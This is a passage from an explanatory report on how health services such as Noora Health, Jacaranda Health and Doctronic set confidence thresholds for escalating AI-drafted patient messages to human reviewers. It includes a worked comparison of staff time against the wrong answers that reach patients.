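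The number of past successes also doesn't show whether a particular patient's renewal is safe. After the 250th renewal, a patient's safety depends on whether the software detects that her case is unusual, for example because she has started another medicine or developed a side effect. Doctronic doesn't appear to have published a numeric confidence threshold for such cases. Most prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey did not support unsupervised refills.

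### Has any health service published its threshold and its misses?

No live health service appears to have published both the confidence threshold it uses and the share of errors that the threshold catches. Jacaranda Health's directors gave a 90% threshold for PROMPTS, but it applied only to the topic of a message, and they didn't report how many wrong replies scored above it. The Carnegie Mellon paper reports both thresholds and recall, but the thresholds are for similarity to danger signs, and the results come from a test before launch.

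Even Noora Health, which publishes more than most, does not report how many emergencies TRACE missed in use. Its nurses already read the unflagged messages, so it could estimate the number fairly easily by checking a sample of them. The same check on a chatbot that answers patients directly would require extra staff.

Until an operator publishes such figures, a clinic can't learn from others' experience whether a threshold of 80% or 95% works better. A vendor that recommends a threshold should at least be able to say how many wrong answers scored above it in a real service.

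### Staff time and missed errors

This comparison of a threshold with full review uses the earlier example of 1,000 draft answers, 100 of them wrong. Each review again takes four minutes, and the threshold escalates 150 drafts, including 60 of the wrong ones. The last column is for a reviewer who misses two-thirds of wrong drafts, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did.

| Design | Staff time | Wrong answers that reach patients, perfect reviewer | Wrong answers that reach patients, reviewer who misses two-thirds |
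|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 hours | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold | 10 hours | 40 | 80 |
| Review of everything | 67 hours | 0 | 67 |

Full review takes 57 more hours than threshold-based review. With a perfect reviewer, it stops 40 more wrong answers, at a little under an hour and a half each. With the weaker reviewer, it stops only 13 more, at over four hours each. The clinic would probably do more good by using those hours to give reviewers longer with the riskiest drafts.

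The weaker reviewer might do even worse under full review than the table suggests, because only one draft in ten would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the escalated queue.

Rules like TRACE's don't fit in this table because they flag dangerous messages rather than wrong answers. If they flagged 18.7% of the 1,000 messages, staff would spend about 12 hours on them, but a false answer to a routine question would still go out. A confidence threshold, by contrast, lets through a confident reply even to a woman who should be on her way to hospital.

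A clinic could use both the rules and the threshold, and send staff any message that either one flags. Even if the two never flagged the same message, staff would review 337 messages in about 22 hours, a third of the time that full review takes. The threshold might also catch some of the emergencies that the rules miss, if the model is less sure of its answers to them. Nobody appears to have tested this on real messages. Noora Health could, because its clinicians have already labelled the 28 emergencies that TRACE missed.
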